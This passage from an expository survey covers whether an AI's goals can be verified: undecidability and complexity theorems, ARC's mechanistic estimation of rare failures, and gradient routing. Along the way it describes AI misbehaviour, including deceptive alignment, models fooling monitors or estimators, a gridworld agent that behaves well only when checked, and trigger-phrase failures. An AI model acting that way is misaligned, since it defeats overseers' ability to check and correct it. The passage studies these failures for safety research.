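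| Task and method | Disagreement near boundaries | Largest overlap | Meets the contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 topics (DBPedia), trained masks | 5.2% | 36% | Yes |
| 14 topics (DBPedia), Wanda | 1.0% | 99% | No |
| 4 news topics (AG News), trained masks | 21% | 40% | No |

Wanda's components were almost perfectly faithful, but only because they were nearly identical to one another. The two vision models, ResNet-34 and DeiT-small, failed with every method tried. As their components became more distinct, the components agreed less with the original model. Lee and colleagues suggest that language models store information about each class in separate places, while vision models spread it over shared features. The evidence for this contrast is weak because one of the two language tasks also failed.

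Researchers hope that verifying several small components will be much faster than verifying one large network. According to the paper's introduction, decomposition significantly improves the scalability of verification, but the experiments measured agreement and overlap, not verification time. The conclusion lists the connection to verification as future work. The measured gain comes from cutting networks between layers, as Duong and colleagues did.

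This contract also falls short of the assume-guarantee rule. On the 14-topic task, Lee and colleagues estimated from a sample that the components disagreed with the original network on about one in twenty of the inputs near its boundaries. For one class, the component on its own disagreed with the original about half the time. Proving a property of the components would therefore not prove it of the original network, because the property could fail on the inputs where the two differ.

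### From accuracy to goals

All these proofs concern tasks for which someone can write down what counts as correct. For example, the largest of four numbers can be defined in one line. Proofs about small changes to an image don't require a definition of what a cat looks like, because they compare the network's answer with its answer to the unchanged image. Gross and colleagues note that their method can handle any aspect of performance that has a formal specification, meaning a definition precise enough for a computer to apply.

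A goal property usually lacks a formal definition. To prove that an agent never buys shares in a coal company, someone has to define "coal company" and "buys". It is unclear whether a railway that earns most of its money from carrying coal counts, or whether the agent may buy a fund that holds coal shares. A computer could check purchases against a list of forbidden stock codes, but an agent that wanted to profit from coal could obey the list and buy the fund. A property such as "the agent does not deceive its users" is even harder to define, because it depends on what the agent represents as true and what its users will conclude. Shorter proofs and faster computers don't solve this problem, because a proof needs a precisely stated property.

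Accuracy is also an average, while a goal property often has to hold in every case. A guarantee of 95.3% accuracy still allows for errors on nearly 800,000 of the 17 million inputs. Gross said on AXRP that the same strategies can address claims about every input, because they already divide the inputs into cases and find the worst result in each, but that the guarantees might become much weaker. A typical model among the 151 gets about 13,000 inputs wrong, so the claim that it always finds the largest number is false. A trained network may similarly have no exact goal property to prove, only a strong tendency with rare exceptions.

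The proofs about the 151 models cover one answer to one input, whereas an agent acts many times and its earlier actions affect what it reads later. The feedback version of the assume-guarantee rule is designed for this, but it requires defining a set of safe states that the agent never leaves and in which it has not abandoned its goal. For a language model with fixed weights, the state is the text in its context. One would have to describe a class of texts where the model acts on its goal after reading any of them, and where any text in the class remains in it after the model and its environment add to it.

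The experiments with the simulated investment fund show how hard it would be to define that class. Some models that kept their goal under pressure from emails lost it after reading another model's record. A definition of safe texts would have to exclude such records, and the proof would then rest on the assumption that the environment never supplies one.

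## Undecidability and complexity results

Some arguments that an AI's goals can't be verified start from theorems about which questions one program can answer about another, and how much computation the answers take. These arguments don't depend on any claim about the AI's parts, so if the theorems ruled out verification, it would matter little whether a trained network had modules.

### Rice's theorem

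The halting problem is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved that no program can do this in every case. Suppose that a program H could. Then one could write a program D that reads the text of any program p and uses H to check whether p would stop when reading its own text. D runs forever if p would stop, and stops if p would run forever. When D reads its own text, it stops if and only if it runs forever, which is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

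In 1953, Rice extended this result to almost every question about what programs do. He proved that if a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others don't, then no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether the program has it. The theorem does not cover whether a program is within a length limit, which anyone can check by counting.

Suppose a verifier could tell whether any given trading program ever buys coal shares. For any program P and input w, we can write a trading program that runs P on w and then buys coal shares. It buys them exactly when P stops on w, so the verifier would solve the halting problem, which no program can do. The same construction works for other properties if the purchase is replaced with a suitable behaviour.

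This trading program is perfectly modular. One module runs P, another buys shares, and the only link between them is a signal sent at most once. It is easy to prove what the buying module does when the signal arrives, and the only difficulty is determining whether it will arrive. Rice's theorem therefore cannot show that a lack of modules prevents verification.

### Some programs and every program

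In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) apply Rice's theorem to AI. They assume we already have a judge, a function that approves or rejects each output of an AI given its input. The theorem implies that no verifier can determine, for every AI program, whether the judge would approve all its outputs. They also show how to construct, for any supposed verifier, a program it would misclassify. The program runs the verifier on its own code, then produces outputs the judge would reject if the verdict is "aligned" and outputs the judge would approve if the verdict is "misaligned".

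Related results use other theorems from logic. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) shows that no fixed formal verifier can certify every case in which an AI complies with a policy, because some cases have no short description. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) surveyed such theorems, including Rice's, and concluded that they rule out "100%-guarantees for security".

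Rice's theorem rules out any single procedure that gives the right answer for every program, but it allows proofs about particular programs. For example, it is easy to prove that a program whose only instruction is to print "0" never buys coal shares. The theorem also allows a verifier that is never wrong but sometimes answers "don't know". Developers who deployed only the systems it approved would have to reject some safe ones, but would never deploy an unsafe one because of a wrong verdict.

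Melo and colleagues similarly argue that engineers can start with a finite set of components and operations that provably have a property, and combine them into infinitely many systems that also provably have it. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* is more pessimistic and holds that certifying a system across open-ended conditions of use is generally infeasible, but this claim is also about the general case.

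### Static and dynamic verification

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) separates two questions. The static question is whether an algorithm can determine if a fixed system has a safety property. The dynamic question is whether an algorithm can determine in advance if a system that has the property now will still have it after its next self-modification.

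For the static question, he relies on Rice's theorem. For the dynamic one, he represents self-modification as a rule that turns each program into its successor, and assumes that the successor's behaviour depends only on the present program's behaviour. Whether a modification changes a program's safety status then depends only on what the present program computes, so Rice's theorem applies again. No algorithm can determine for every program whether its status will change, as long as the rule makes at least one safe program unsafe and does not turn a program that never answers into a safe one.

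Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate, but his own example shows that this does not follow. The property in the example is that a program gives an answer on every input, and the rule turns each program into one that answers on no input except possibly 0. Every program that has the property loses it at the next step, so anyone who knew that a program had it could predict the loss with certainty. The only undecidable question is whether a program has the property to begin with.

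Under other rules, a certificate about the present doesn't help. For example, if each successor answers question 1 the way its predecessor would have answered question 2, proving that the current program answers question 1 safely doesn't show that its successor will. But some rules make persistence easy to prove. If a trading agent can rewrite everything except a final filter that blocks orders for coal shares, it will never place such an order, however much its behaviour otherwise changes. Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that his theorem may not apply if a system can choose only from a small, fixed set of self-modifications, though he says this restriction sacrifices some capacity for self-improvement.

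He also argues that a second AI cannot solve the problem by supervising the first. A weaker supervisor would see only part of the system's behaviour and could miss a violation, while a supervisor as capable as the system would be just as hard to verify. However, the argument about weaker supervisors depends on them only observing behaviour. A supervisor that reads the system's code can establish facts about infinitely many cases, just as the proof about the ring of cells covered rings of every size. It could even be a simple proof checker, with the system supplying the proofs.

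### Memory, tools and loops

A neural network with fixed weights performs a limited number of operations on each input and then stops. Melo and colleagues point out that if an input has L bits, one could in principle run the network and the judge on all 2^L of them. Whether the judge approves every output is therefore decidable, however long the check would take.

A language model runs in a loop, producing one token at a time until it produces a special end token. Because it might never produce one, developers also set a maximum length. An agent puts the model inside a larger loop, in which it acts, reads the results and continues. Melo and colleagues warn that such a loop can make verification undecidable again, even though every pass through the network stops.

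Whether goal stability is decidable depends on memory. If an agent and everything it uses have M bits of memory in total, they can be in at most 2^M states. Without outside input or random choices, they must repeat a state within 2^M steps and then cycle forever, so in principle one could observe every state they will ever reach by following them until one repeats. With unlimited memory, they might never repeat a state.

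Tools can give an agent the memory its network lacks. An agent that can run any code, with no limit on time or storage, could run the program P and buy coal shares when P halts. Verifying this agent requires analysing the code it runs as well as its network. If the agent writes that code or rewrites its own, the verifier cannot list in advance the programs to check. A limit on total memory would make the question decidable again.

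Gumbau Mezquita agrees that one fixed finite system is decidable but objects that finiteness is not enough, because Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can determine whether any given property holds across all finite configurations. This matters for a system that may keep moving to larger machines without limit. If a developer sets a maximum size, the number of configurations is finite but may still be too large to check. Melo and colleagues suggest aiming for something like 2^80 possible states rather than 2^1,000,000.

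### Simple neurons

For finite networks, the obstacle is the amount of computation required. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied networks of ReLU neurons, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The problem is to determine whether any input in a given range produces an output that meets a given condition. For example, one could check whether a collision-avoidance network ever reports no danger when another aircraft is close and on a collision course.

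This problem is NP-complete, so few researchers expect there to be a method that finds such inputs quickly in every case, although running the network is enough to check a proposed one. The reason is that ReLU neurons can do logic. If x and y are each 0 (false) or 1 (true), then

- "x and y" is ReLU(x + y − 1)
- "x or y" is 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y)
- "not x" is 1 − x.

A network can therefore compute any logical formula. Deciding whether its output can be 1 means deciding whether some combination of true and false values makes the formula true, which is a standard NP-complete problem.

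A straightforward verifier checks two cases for each neuron, one in which it outputs 0 and one in which it passes on its sum. Once every neuron's case is fixed, the remaining problem is linear and easy to solve, but n neurons give up to 2^n combinations, or about 10^90 for 300 neurons. Katz and colleagues nevertheless proved several properties of 300-neuron networks from a family of 45 prototype collision-avoidance networks for drones. One property was that a network always reports no conflict if the other aircraft is far enough away. Their program checks both cases for a neuron only when it has to, and many neurons don't affect whether the property holds.

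Later work looked for restrictions that would make the problem easy:

- Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired flaws in an earlier proof of NP-completeness and showed that the problem is still NP-hard with a single layer between input and output.
- *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) found that small weights and few connections per neuron do not help either.
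- *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) counts against the hope that the hard cases depend on perfectly tuned weights.
- *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) gives a more encouraging result. It asks whether a layer ever gives the same output for two different inputs. This is also hard in general, but the paper's algorithm is efficient when the layer has few inputs, however many neurons it has.

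Verification can also be hard for narrow networks. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) proves that verification is NP-complete for networks with a single number as input and only four neurons per layer, if the number of layers is unlimited. Verification is easy with one neuron per layer, and its complexity with two or three is still an open question.

In such a network, only four numbers pass from each layer to the next, but each number can encode many true-or-false choices in its digits. Bournez and colleagues write numbers in base 4 and use the digit 1 for "true" and 3 for "false", so "true, false, true" becomes 0.131, which equals 29/64. The layers read the digits one at a time. Larger problems require more precision, and a 16-bit number has room for at most eight such digits. Anyone trying to verify a network through a narrow interface should therefore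 count the bits that cross it as well as the signals.

### Very long texts

Transformers can be harder still to verify. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies a simplified kind in which each position in a text takes information from just one other position, instead of a weighted mixture of many. The transformer accepts or rejects each text, and the paper considers the problem of deciding whether it accepts any text at all. If "accept" meant buying coal shares, the problem would be to decide whether the agent could ever buy them. The paper also considers whether two transformers accept exactly the same texts, which a verifier might want to know about a model before and after further training.

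Both problems are EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory needed to solve them can grow exponentially with the size of the transformer. Provably, no fast algorithm solves every case of either problem, whereas fast algorithms might still be found for NP-complete problems.

The proof uses the fact that a small transformer can check that a text consists of blocks numbered 0000, 0001, 0010 and so on up to 1111, by comparing each block's number with the one before. Four digits give 16 blocks, and N digits give 2^N. Bergsträßer and colleagues then arrange such blocks in rows, where each row records one step of a computation, and the transformer compares each block with the block that has the same number in the previous row. This lets a small transformer check a computation that uses an enormous amount of memory.

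In one family of these transformers, the shortest text that the nth member accepts has at least 2^(2^n) symbols. For n = 10, that is more than 10^308 symbols, compared with about 10^80 atoms in the observable universe, so no agent will ever read such a text. If the text has to fit in a context window of, say, a million tokens, the problem is in NP, because anyone can check a proposed text by running the model on it.

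Bergsträßer and colleagues also show that the problem can be solved with fewer resources, though still exponential ones, if every layer looks only backwards and picks the earliest of several equally good positions. Such transformers cannot count as high, because the counting relies on finding the most recent matching position. The researchers suggest looking for other kinds of transformer with this limit. It is not yet known how far the result extends to the attention in actual language models, which mixes information from many positions.

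### Worst inputs and worst systems

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) proves that deciding whether a system is safe on every input is coNP-complete. Katz and colleagues studied the complementary problem of whether some input makes a system misbehave. Yao's proof turns any logical formula into a system that is safe only if the formula is true for every assignment of true or false to its variables.

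A proof that a system is safe may have to be much longer than a counterexample showing that one is unsafe. If NP and coNP are different classes, as most researchers believe, some safe systems have no short proof of safety in any proof system, so better methods of finding proofs would not help with them.

Yao argues that the difficulty persists even if we tolerate a small error rate, and that a tolerance of one in a billion is well within the intractable range for complex systems. But his theorem covers only tolerances below the lowest nonzero error rate a system could have. If a system's input has 100 bits and all inputs are equally likely, that rate is 1/2^100, or about 10^-30. One in a billion is far larger, so the theorem does not cover it, and the gap grows with longer inputs.

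Complexity results describe the hardest cases, and supporters of these arguments defend that focus. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* says that a general guarantee must also hold in rare and difficult cases. Yao argues that a capable AI with bad objectives would search for situations where its safeguards fail, which would make every deployment a worst case.

These are good reasons to care about the worst input to a given system, but the worst case in a complexity result is the system whose safety is hardest to determine. A developer verifying one network needs a proof that covers all of its inputs, but not a method that also works for networks built to encode difficult logical formulas. For example, the proofs about the collision-avoidance networks cover every input in the stated range, even though the same method would take far too long on some other networks.

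The hardest systems matter if someone might choose a system to defeat the verifier, since a programmer can hide a program's structure. They would also matter if training happened to produce hard cases. The theorems do not show whether it does, and the collision-avoidance networks are too small to settle the question for large language models.

### Guaranteeing a property from the start

Melo and colleagues conclude that developers should choose an architecture that guarantees a property, instead of training an arbitrary system and trying to verify it afterwards. They emphasise halting. A counter could force an agent, after a fixed number of steps, into a final state from which no input could restart it. They suggest having few enough final states, perhaps about 32, for human experts to examine each one.

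They also propose giving the agent a reason to stop by making its utility R(s) − C(t), where R(s) is the reward for reaching state s and C(t) is a cost that rises with time t until it exceeds any possible reward. This is a weaker safeguard than a counter because it works only if the agent actually maximises that utility, and a trained network may not. A counter outside the network works whatever the network maximises, provided that the agent can neither change the counter nor start a copy of itself without one.

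Melo and colleagues acknowledge that halting does not make an agent safe. An agent can do plenty of harm before it halts, and checking a system that always halts may still take far too much computation. Guaranteed halting does make it possible to run the judge on every output before it takes effect and replace any rejected output with a harmless default. The judge then approves everything the combined system does, and no one has to verify the network. This guarantee still holds after further training of the network, as long as the training does not change the judge.

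This guarantees a goal property only if the judge captures it. A judge that checks one order at a time could approve a hundred purchases that each look harmless but together give the agent control of a coal company. To prevent this, the judge would have to check the agent's whole history, and someone would have to specify which histories are acceptable.

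## Estimating rare failures without a proof

A proof has to allow for the worst combination of the effects it leaves out, so it often guarantees much less than is true. Assuming that those effects are unrelated and mostly cancel can give a more realistic estimate, at the expense of certainty. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on AI alignment theory, wants to use such assumptions to calculate from a network's weights how often it would fail badly, even if nobody has ever seen it fail.

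Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, imagines a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers could show it fake newspapers from 2032, but an intelligent model might notice inconsistencies and realise it was being tested. They could instead leave blanks for details they can't guess, such as the president's name, and fill them in at random. A tiny fraction of these newspapers might convince the model, though the testers would probably never sample one. But someone who analysed the weights might find three neurons that each check one detail, and see that the model misbehaves when all three are active.

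### The presumption of independence

ARC's basic assumption is the presumption of independence, which Christiano, Neyman and Xu set out in a 2022 paper. It means treating quantities as unrelated until you find a reason to link them. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example in which a catastrophe requires three independent events, each with a probability of one in a million, so the probability of the catastrophe is 10^-18. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about 3 million samples, while observing the catastrophe itself would take about 10^18.

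The estimate is accurate only if the events are independent. Suppose each of the three neurons in Hilton's example is active exactly when the year is 2032. They are then always active together, so the probability that all three are active is one in a million, a trillion times the estimate.

ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it follows from the structure of the network and does not assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. It has no formal definition of the term, but it gives an example. Suppose a rough analysis of a network with n input bits suggests that its average output is 0, and the network then outputs 1 on each of 100 test inputs. Sampling would give an estimate of 1 for the average, but a mechanistic estimate would be only 100/2^n, because nothing yet links the tested inputs to the untested ones. If the network does always output 1, the mechanistic estimate is badly wrong,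 but ARC expects there to be a short explanation of why it does, which would correct the estimate. ARC deliberately avoids extrapolating from tests because a model that behaves well in them may not behave well elsewhere.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that mechanistic estimates can always compete with sampling. Mike Winer of ARC gives an average-case version in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026). It states that for any network architecture and degree of precision, some mechanistic estimator does at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks with that architecture.

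A stronger version covers every network, however its weights came about, but it gives the estimator an explanation of the network that is at most about as long as the list of weights. The explanation could cheat by simply stating the answer, so the principle requires good answers to a whole range of questions. If M(c, x) is the network's output on question c and random input x, and G(c) is the estimate of its average over x, then the requirement is

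average over c of (G(c) − E[M(c, x)])² ≤ ε² × average over c of Var[M(c, x)].

The right-hand side is the squared error expected from 1/ε² samples. The estimator's running time may exceed the time needed for those samples by at most a constant factor.

The argument for the principle is that a surprising result must have a cause. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits looks as if it should output 1 half the time, but does so 49% of the time. Detecting the difference by sampling takes about 10,000 runs. The cause may be that several parts of the circuit reuse the same inputs and are therefore correlated, in which case the explanation can include that correlation. Or it may be that only the first ten bits affect the output, and the circuit happens to output 1 on slightly fewer than half of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation can then identify those bits, and the estimator can check the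 combinations.

### Carrying a distribution through a network

ARC's main method is cumulant propagation. Cumulants are numbers that describe a probability distribution. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order ones are variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve, including correlations among three or more neurons.

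A network with three neurons is enough to see how the method works. The input x follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. One neuron outputs x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, and another outputs −x if x is negative and 0 otherwise. The third neuron adds up these two outputs, subtracts 1, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. To estimate its average output without running the network:

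1. Start with the mean and variance of the input.
2. Calculate the cumulants of the first two neurons. Each has mean 0.40 and variance 0.34, and their covariance is −0.16, because one is always off when the other is on.
3. Combine them. Their sum minus 1 has mean −0.20 and variance 0.34 + 0.34 − 2 × 0.16 = 0.36.
4. Calculate what the third neuron would output on average if that sum followed a bell curve with this mean and variance.

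The result is 0.153. The table compares it with a cruder calculation and a finer one:

| What the calculation tracks | Estimated average output |
|---|---|
| Means and variances, with the two neurons treated as independent | 0.238 |
| Also their covariance | 0.153 |
| Also the skewness of their sum, a third-order cumulant | 0.165 |
| Exact answer | 0.167 |

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, applied the method to large, fully connected networks with random weights. They track the cumulants up to a chosen order K through every layer. They can compute exactly how multiplying by the weights changes the cumulants. For the nonlinear function at each neuron, they use a Hermite expansion, a series of polynomials that fits the function best where a bell curve has most of its probability, and drop the terms that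 should be small. They then read the mean of the output from the final cumulants.

The dropped terms are small because different neurons in a wide random network are barely correlated. If each layer has n neurons, the covariance between two different neurons in a layer is typically of order 1/√n, or about 1/16 at a width of 256, and the dropped terms contain powers of this covariance. But a neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, which doesn't shrink as the network gets wider, so Wu and colleagues also track cumulants of powers of each neuron's output. For odd K, they add one number that summarises part of the next order. Without these two corrections, the error stopped falling as width increased.

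The method requires weakly correlated activations, which random weights provide. It doesn't require weakly connected modules, since every neuron in these networks receives signals from the whole previous layer.

### Results for random networks

Estimating an average to within ε by sampling takes about 1/ε² runs. In a network with n neurons per layer, each run uses about n² weights per layer, so the total time is of order n²/ε². Wu and colleagues proved that their best method takes time of order n/ε² when the number of layers is fixed. The proof assumes that neurons apply polynomial functions and that the target squared error, ε², is at most of order 1/n². The error is averaged over random choices of weights.

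They tested the method on ReLU networks with 256 neurons per layer. With four hidden layers, it beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, and sometimes needed less than a hundredth as many arithmetic operations for the same error. With two hidden layers, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000. With eight, they started to do worse than sampling once K reached 4. These comparisons count operations, and ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) notes that the method often takes longer to run than sampling because ARC has not seriously tried to optimise it for hardware.

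The tests on rare events are more relevant to goal stability. Wu and colleagues changed the last step of a network with four hidden layers so that it output 1 if a neuron's input exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise, which makes the average output the probability of a rare event. They allowed about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network. For events with a probability of about 1 in 570,000, the method's typical error was less than 30% of the true probability. A sample of 5,695 runs would miss such an event 99% of the time, and would overestimate its probability about a hundredfold if it caught one. The method outperformed the alternatives until the probabilities fell close to 1 in 57 million.

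ARC acknowledges that its methods break down as depth grows, even in untrained networks, and in 2026 it launched a public contest to improve on them. The first phase used networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons, and the best entries tended to be variations on sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. The organisers then switched to 16 layers of 1,024 neurons to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive.

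### Correlations that training creates

Training can create important correlations among many neurons at once. Suppose neurons a and b each output +1 or −1 at random, and neuron c outputs their product. Any two of the three are uncorrelated, so a calculation that stops at the second order gives a 1/8 chance that all three are +1. The true chance is 1/4, because c is +1 whenever a and b both are. If 20 neurons are linked this way, any 19 of them are independent, and only a 20th-order cumulant reveals the link. There are about 10^29 ways to choose 20 neurons out of 256, which is too many to track.

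ARC suspects that the estimator could work if given advice about which higher-order correlations to track. But the method doesn't yet do this, and even tiny trained networks are hard to analyze. ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of such networks, some of which find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. ARC says it more or less fully understands one with 32 weights, but not one with 432 weights and 16 neurons. It has worked out what five of those neurons do, including one that stores approximately the largest number before the latest number. These five form nearly isolated circuits, whereas most of the other 11 are more densely connected. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough even to match sampling with a mechanistic estimate of this network's accuracy.

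ARC has also tested other methods on small trained language models. In experiments that Hilton describes, the models had one to four layers, and the rare event was a model ranking a particular word, such as "tree", as the most likely next token. One method split the final activations into two parts and treated them as independent. It beat plain sampling, but importance sampling did better. Importance sampling draws inputs that make the event more common, then corrects for this by giving an input drawn 1,000 times too often a thousandth of the weight. Hilton's group has since turned to theory and simpler networks.

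### Pieces that cannot coordinate

Checking each neuron in a trained network separately would not rule out deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while pursuing some other goal. Winer argues that deceptive alignment, like all cognition, lies in how components interact, so a network could be deceptive even though each neuron is too simple to deceive anyone. He therefore wants to break the network down into pieces that are both simple and unable to "conspire". Neurons are simple enough, but they could still "conspire" because their activations are correlated.

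In many of ARC's methods, the pieces are terms that add up to the final estimate, such as the correction for skewness in the three-neuron example, rather than components of the network. Winer wants terms that are "subjectively" uncorrelated, meaning that a smart observer with limited computing power would see no link between them.

The estimate requires its terms to be unrelated, so that their errors mostly cancel. This differs from near-decomposability because the network's components can still interact strongly. But training might have arranged the network so that the errors add up instead of cancelling. A deceptive model might well be arranged this way, so ARC has to find whatever structure links the terms.

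ARC hopes to find a network's structure by watching the network being trained. Most cryptographers think that a program's structure can be hidden so thoroughly that no efficient observer could learn more from the finished code than from running it. If a network's weights were obfuscated in this way, analysing them after training would be hopeless. Winer therefore wants to record each piece of structure as training adds it. In the "train and explain" version of ARC's principle, a second program runs alongside training and builds the explanation in about the same time, so the total computation roughly doubles.

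ARC compares the plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, and updating the advice after each training step is the inductive step, which ARC expects to be much harder. If the plan worked, developers could get a new estimate after every round of training.

They would also have to trust the record of training, because ARC does not require the estimator to check the explanation. Suppose the training program tried many sets of weights and kept one that, by chance, failed unusually often. The recording program could report this, but there might be no short proof of it.

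### Objections and replies

Explaining a trained network may be too hard, and Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, accepts that this is a serious risk. *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) describes two bets. The first is that all computational phenomena have good explanations, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation of a phenomenon is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, and he puts its chances at "less than 50-50". He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete. If ARC is going to fail, he sees a significant probability that this will become clear within 6 to 12 months.

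Christiano's evidence for the second bet is that mathematicians, working by hand, have found thousands of interesting phenomena and reliably explained them. He hopes that gradient descent, which finds much more complex behaviour, could also find explanations for it. But Simon's worry about complex systems applies here too, since mathematicians may mostly have noticed the phenomena they could explain. Anthropic's interpretability team also used to aim at fully understanding networks' mechanisms. Lindsey reports that the team now gives more weight to work that could help with safety within 18 months.

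Even a successful estimator might be wrong about a particular network. Winer says that an estimate can be terrible if its independence assumptions are false. He replies that some further argument would then explain the failure, and the estimator could take that argument as advice. This reply is hard to test, because ARC could attribute any failure to missing advice. Whether an estimator matches sampling for the same amount of computation is a better test, because it has a definite answer.

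ARC also wants developers to train models to lower the estimated risk, which could reward models that fool the estimator. When a commenter raised this, Christiano replied that a deceptive model can behave exactly like a good one throughout training, so no penalty based on behaviour can tell them apart. An estimate based on mechanisms could also account for how the model would behave in other situations, but this helps only if the estimator captures the relevant mechanism. If it misses one, training could favour models that fail through that mechanism. Wu and colleagues' open problems include networks chosen by an adversary.

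The method also leaves open which goal property to estimate. Winer calls this the most neglected part of ARC's agenda. One option is a catastrophe detector, such as a team of language models that investigates each output, but a smarter model might fool the detector. Winer's colleagues have also hoped to detect when a model gets a good result for the wrong reasons. He says he can't begin to explain how that would work, and the idea is mostly on hold.

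Christiano says the estimator could give the probability that an investigation of some incident would find something horribly wrong. It would never report that a model is "trying" to take over, but this probability should rise sharply when the model starts trying. He concedes that this misses a takeover that no investigation would uncover. Another commenter objected that alignment is a relation between a model, people's intentions and the circumstances, so the weights cannot determine which differences matter. Christiano plans to begin with precisely defined phenomena, and he says his account of the harder cases is far from complete. Proofs have the same difficulty, because they also need a precisely stated property.

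### What an estimate would say about goal stability

Suppose ARC succeeds, and a developer calculates that a trading agent buys coal shares on one input in a billion. The developer still can't say the agent never buys them. If the agent handles a billion inputs a day, it will make about one such purchase a day.

The estimate also depends on which inputs the agent receives. Winer accepts that developers have to learn this from data, because analysing a model's weights can't show how often people ask for help with homework. He considers this safe because nature hasn't been optimised to fool us, though the model may have been. But some of an agent's inputs come from people who do want to fool it. If the agent buys coal shares only when it reads a certain phrase, anyone who learns the phrase can trigger a purchase every time. The estimate could still be valuable because it might reveal a failure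 that no test had produced, which the developer could then train the model to avoid.

An estimator that is accurate on average may be inaccurate for a particular network. If its mean squared error over random networks is ε², its error exceeds 10ε on at most 1% of them. But trained networks are not random, and training might produce networks from that 1% much more often than random sampling would.

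Failure rates are harder to estimate for long operation than for single inputs. A language model uses the same weights for every token. ARC expects networks that reuse their weights at every step to be much harder to analyse, even with random weights, because such networks are much more likely to contain interesting structure. A failure rate calculated for fresh conversations may not hold in long ones, as the drift in the simulated investment fund suggests.

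The developer would also have to update the estimate after every round of further training or self-modification. A higher estimate would be evidence that the new network was less likely to keep to its goal, but the developer could not tell from a steady estimate whether the goal would survive the next change.

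## Building systems whose goals can be checked

Most of the methods described so far are attempts to prove or estimate something about an existing network. Developers could instead change the system. They could train the network so that whatever matters for its goals is in a known place, or leave the network as it is and prove something about the components around it.

### Choosing where a network learns

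*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to block some of training's changes to a network's weights. Developers label certain examples and reserve a part of the network for them. The whole network still helps to predict a labelled example, but only the reserved part learns from it. Deleting that part after training should remove what the network learned from the labelled examples.

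Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then redraw the pictures. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of the numbers and 5 to 9 to the other. To check for leaks, they trained a new decoder to redraw every digit from the second half alone. It redrew 5 to 9 well but produced almost the same blur for every digit from 0 to 4.

In another experiment, Cloud and colleagues put a small agent on a 5 × 5 grid with a diamond, which they wanted it to reach, and a ghost, which they didn't. In most episodes, the training process had no way to check which one the agent had reached. Ordinary training produced an agent that avoided the ghost when it was being checked and went to a nearby ghost when it wasn't. Cloud and colleagues instead gave the agent a separate module for each goal, and in checked episodes they trained only the module for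 the object it had reached. With only the diamond module switched on, the agent headed for diamonds even in unchecked episodes. When 5% of squares were open to checking, it did about as well as the other methods did with six times as much checking. However, the method requires an agent to still behave coherently without one of its modules, and Cloud and colleagues note that this does not hold in general.

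Later versions work on larger models:

- Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserved one attention head and 64 neurons in each block of a language model for biology. They switched this part off for some of the other text, so that the rest of the model learned to work without it.
- Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, added a small module for each of several sensitive subjects.
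- Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, added two sets of neurons to a finished model before training it further, one to keep and one to delete.

| Study | What it confined | Largest model (weights) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud and colleagues | Virology | 0.7 billion | Deletion also damaged ordinary text prediction, and brief retraining repaired most of this |
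| Shilov and colleagues | Biology | 254 million | About 5–6% more computation for the same general performance |
| Roland and colleagues | Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, Lisp code | 5 billion | No extra training computation, but up to 10% more active weights in some layers |
| Ward and colleagues | Cheating on programming tasks | 32 billion | Often less improvement at the task than with penalties for cheating |

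### How much leaks

Shilov and colleagues measured leakage in models trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the language to remove. In one run they left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it, so about 0.7% had leaked. Among models with 8 to 64 million weights, the larger ones leaked less.

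The other parts of the model learned little Spanish, even though much of the Spanish text had no label. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. Once the reserved part has learned some Spanish from labelled text, it helps to predict unlabelled Spanish too, which leaves less for the other parts to learn. Roland and colleagues found something similar after removing the labels from half their data. Without the relevant module, their model predicted text on a sensitive subject as well as an ordinary model did 60% of the way through its training. A model trained with the labelled text filtered out did as well as the ordinary model at 85%.

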